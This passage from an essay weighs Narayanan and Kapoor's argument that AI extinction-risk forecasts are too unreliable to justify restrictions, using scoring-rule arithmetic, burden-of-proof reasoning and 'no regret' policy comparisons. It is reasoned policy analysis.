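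Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of successful forecasts. An insurer can predict car accidents because it has data on many similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but they say we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

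There is no tested theory of AI extinction risk either. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust a large one would raise. The closest equivalent for AI is an attempt to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. Even if that estimate were right, it wouldn't show whether people would keep control of the AI.

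Narayanan and Kapoor see no more reason to think that the forecasters' record on geopolitics carries over to extinction than to believe a good election forecaster who announces that aliens are about to land. They add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. To have a 95% chance of giving the first a better score, researchers would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

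Those figures overstate the problem because they cover events of every probability, most of which can't reveal the second forecaster's flaw. Researchers would need far fewer events if they looked only at rare ones. If 0.38% is the right probability for a certain kind of event, about 160 cases should on average be enough to favour it over 3% by 20 to one. But nobody has 160 cases similar enough to extinction from AI, so the conclusion still holds.

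Narayanan and Kapoor end with the political argument that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government has to explain its decisions to the people they burden, and it can't do so if the forecaster has no explanation to give. A ban on open models, for example, would definitely harm researchers and companies in order to prevent a danger they may reasonably doubt. So the people who want the restriction bear the burden of proof for their risk estimate.

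### Does refusing to act avoid the problem?

The main reply is that declining to act also rests on an estimate. Karger and colleagues make this point about people who would rather strengthen institutions against all kinds of shock than forecast particular ones. Strengthening institutions is expensive, and deciding which to strengthen first requires at least a rough sense of what is likely. Refusing to state a probability only makes the judgment harder to check. A government that accepts the figures for r and S but rejects the $3 trillion measure because the danger doesn't justify the cost is treating the risk as lower than 0.88%.

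Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they don't accept those figures. In *AI as Normal Technology* they say that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a policy restricts AI, or the harm of breaking a principle of liberal government. But then they should be equally unsure about the harm that restrictions might do. Their confidence that restricting AI would probably increase the risk seems to need an estimate too. Aryeh L. Englander, commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, asks how they can be that confident while calling the forecasts unreliable.

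Their political principle survives this criticism better because it concerns who has to justify a policy. Courts use a similar rule when they make the prosecution prove its case without assuming that the defendant is probably innocent. But the principle can also count against building AI, since people who never agreed to live with the danger could reasonably reject the belief that AI is safe enough to build. British safety rules already limit the risks that companies may impose on the public. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that a factory's dangers are known while the danger from AI is speculative, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question.

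In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, rejects setting "speculative" risks apart and giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example gives that view some support. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The risk was speculative in exactly Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That uncertainty was a reason to study the asteroid more closely, and further measurements resolved it.

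### How far the objection supports measures that pass under both

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and that would help even if the risk is negligible. They call some of these "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and funding for research on risks. Their test is similar to requiring that a measure pass under both forecasts, but stricter. The $500 billion version of the measure passes at 0.38% but fails below about 0.29%, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters may have greatly overestimated the risk. A measure would satisfy them only if its other benefits covered its cost.

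Their objection gives stronger support to conditional measures, at least when the trigger is observable. A rule that takes effect after an AI system has shown a dangerous ability depends less on a forecast than one that takes effect now. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but set a higher bar for measures that act before there is clear evidence of harm, restrict people who didn't cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also name transparency rules and audits as policies that both sides of the debate support.

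A policy meant to work across a range of risk estimates has to work at the top of the range too, as Englander points out. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open models and more competition, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. By their own test, that policy is no more robust than a ban on open models, since each could do serious harm if its supporters are wrong about AI. They suggest being ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

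The objection also has less force against public spending than against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast licences for AI developers, which limit freedom, with funding for defences against AI risks, which doesn't. They also consider research funding an area where compromise is healthy. Taxpayers still pay, but governments routinely spend money on dangers whose size is disputed. If the $3 trillion measure consisted of research and defences, a government could reasonably fund the best parts first and use the arithmetic mean to decide about the rest, in stages it could cancel. Bans and licences would need a better justification than an average of two numbers that nobody can test.
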